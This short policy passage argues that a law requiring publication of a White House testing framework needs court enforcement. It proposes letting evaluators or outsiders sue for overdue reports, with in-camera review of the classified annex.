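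A legal deadline may achieve little if nobody can enforce it. Letters from members of both parties did not get the White House's testing framework released. A publication law would therefore work better if it let the evaluators, or people outside the government, ask a court to order the release of an overdue report. The court could examine the classified annex in private and still require the government to publish the rest.
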